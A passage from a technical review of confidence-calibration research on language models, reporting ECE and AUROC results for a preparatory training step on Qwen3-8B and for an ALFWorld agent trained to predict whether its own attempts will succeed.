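Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues used a preparatory step to correct Qwen3-8B's tendency to state high confidence. They sampled 50 responses to each training question and gave each response a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, 0 or 1. If the model solves a question one time in five, a right answer gets a target of 0.6 and a wrong one gets 0.1, so the average target across responses is 0.2, which matches the success rate. They selected equal numbers of responses for each target value. They also tested the model on subjects other than the one used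 in training.

All the training was on mathematics. With the standard reinforcement learning method, the average ECE was 0.145 on eight mathematics benchmarks, where the model got 65% right, and 0.312 on eight benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, where it got 44% right. With the preparatory step, these averages fell to 0.086 and 0.182. Success was about 21 points lower on the second group in both cases, but ECE was only 0.096 higher with the preparatory step, compared with 0.167 higher without it.

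This study also trained a version that answers with "low", "medium" or "high", which makes it the most direct evidence about labels:

| Labels | ECE: mathematics | ECE: other subjects | AUROC: mathematics | AUROC: other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.177 | 0.241 | 0.736 | 0.642 |
| With the preparatory step | 0.159 | 0.203 | 0.796 | 0.677 |

ECE improves less for labels than for numbers, probably in part because three labels leave few ways to express a low chance of success.

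### Agents that learn their average success rate

Hathidara trained an agent to predict whether its whole attempt at a task would succeed. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. It made six attempts at each task. The reward at each step again used the Brier score to compare the stated confidence with whether that attempt eventually succeeded.

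Four versions of this training lowered the ECE over all steps from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Much of that drop came from learning the average success rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Always predicting 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

The agents learned something beyond the average. At the first step, before any feedback from the simulation, AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. To find the source of the gain, Hathidara first ranked different tasks by the agents' average confidence in the first three steps. AUROC for this ranking rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, although only one of the four increases was statistically significant. A second comparison, between successful and failed attempts at the same task, showed no reliable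 improvement. The agents got better at recognizing tasks they would fail, but not at noticing that a particular attempt was going wrong.

In a second environment, TextWorld, training did improve the comparison between attempts at the same task, by 0.07 in AUROC over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run.

An agent with this training could help a user decide which tasks to delegate, but the ALFWorld results suggest it would be less useful for deciding when to stop a run. The test tasks were new but came from the training environments, and none were from a harder set. An agent that has mainly learned its success rate in one environment could be as badly miscalibrated in a harder one as labels refitted on easy tasks are on hard ones.
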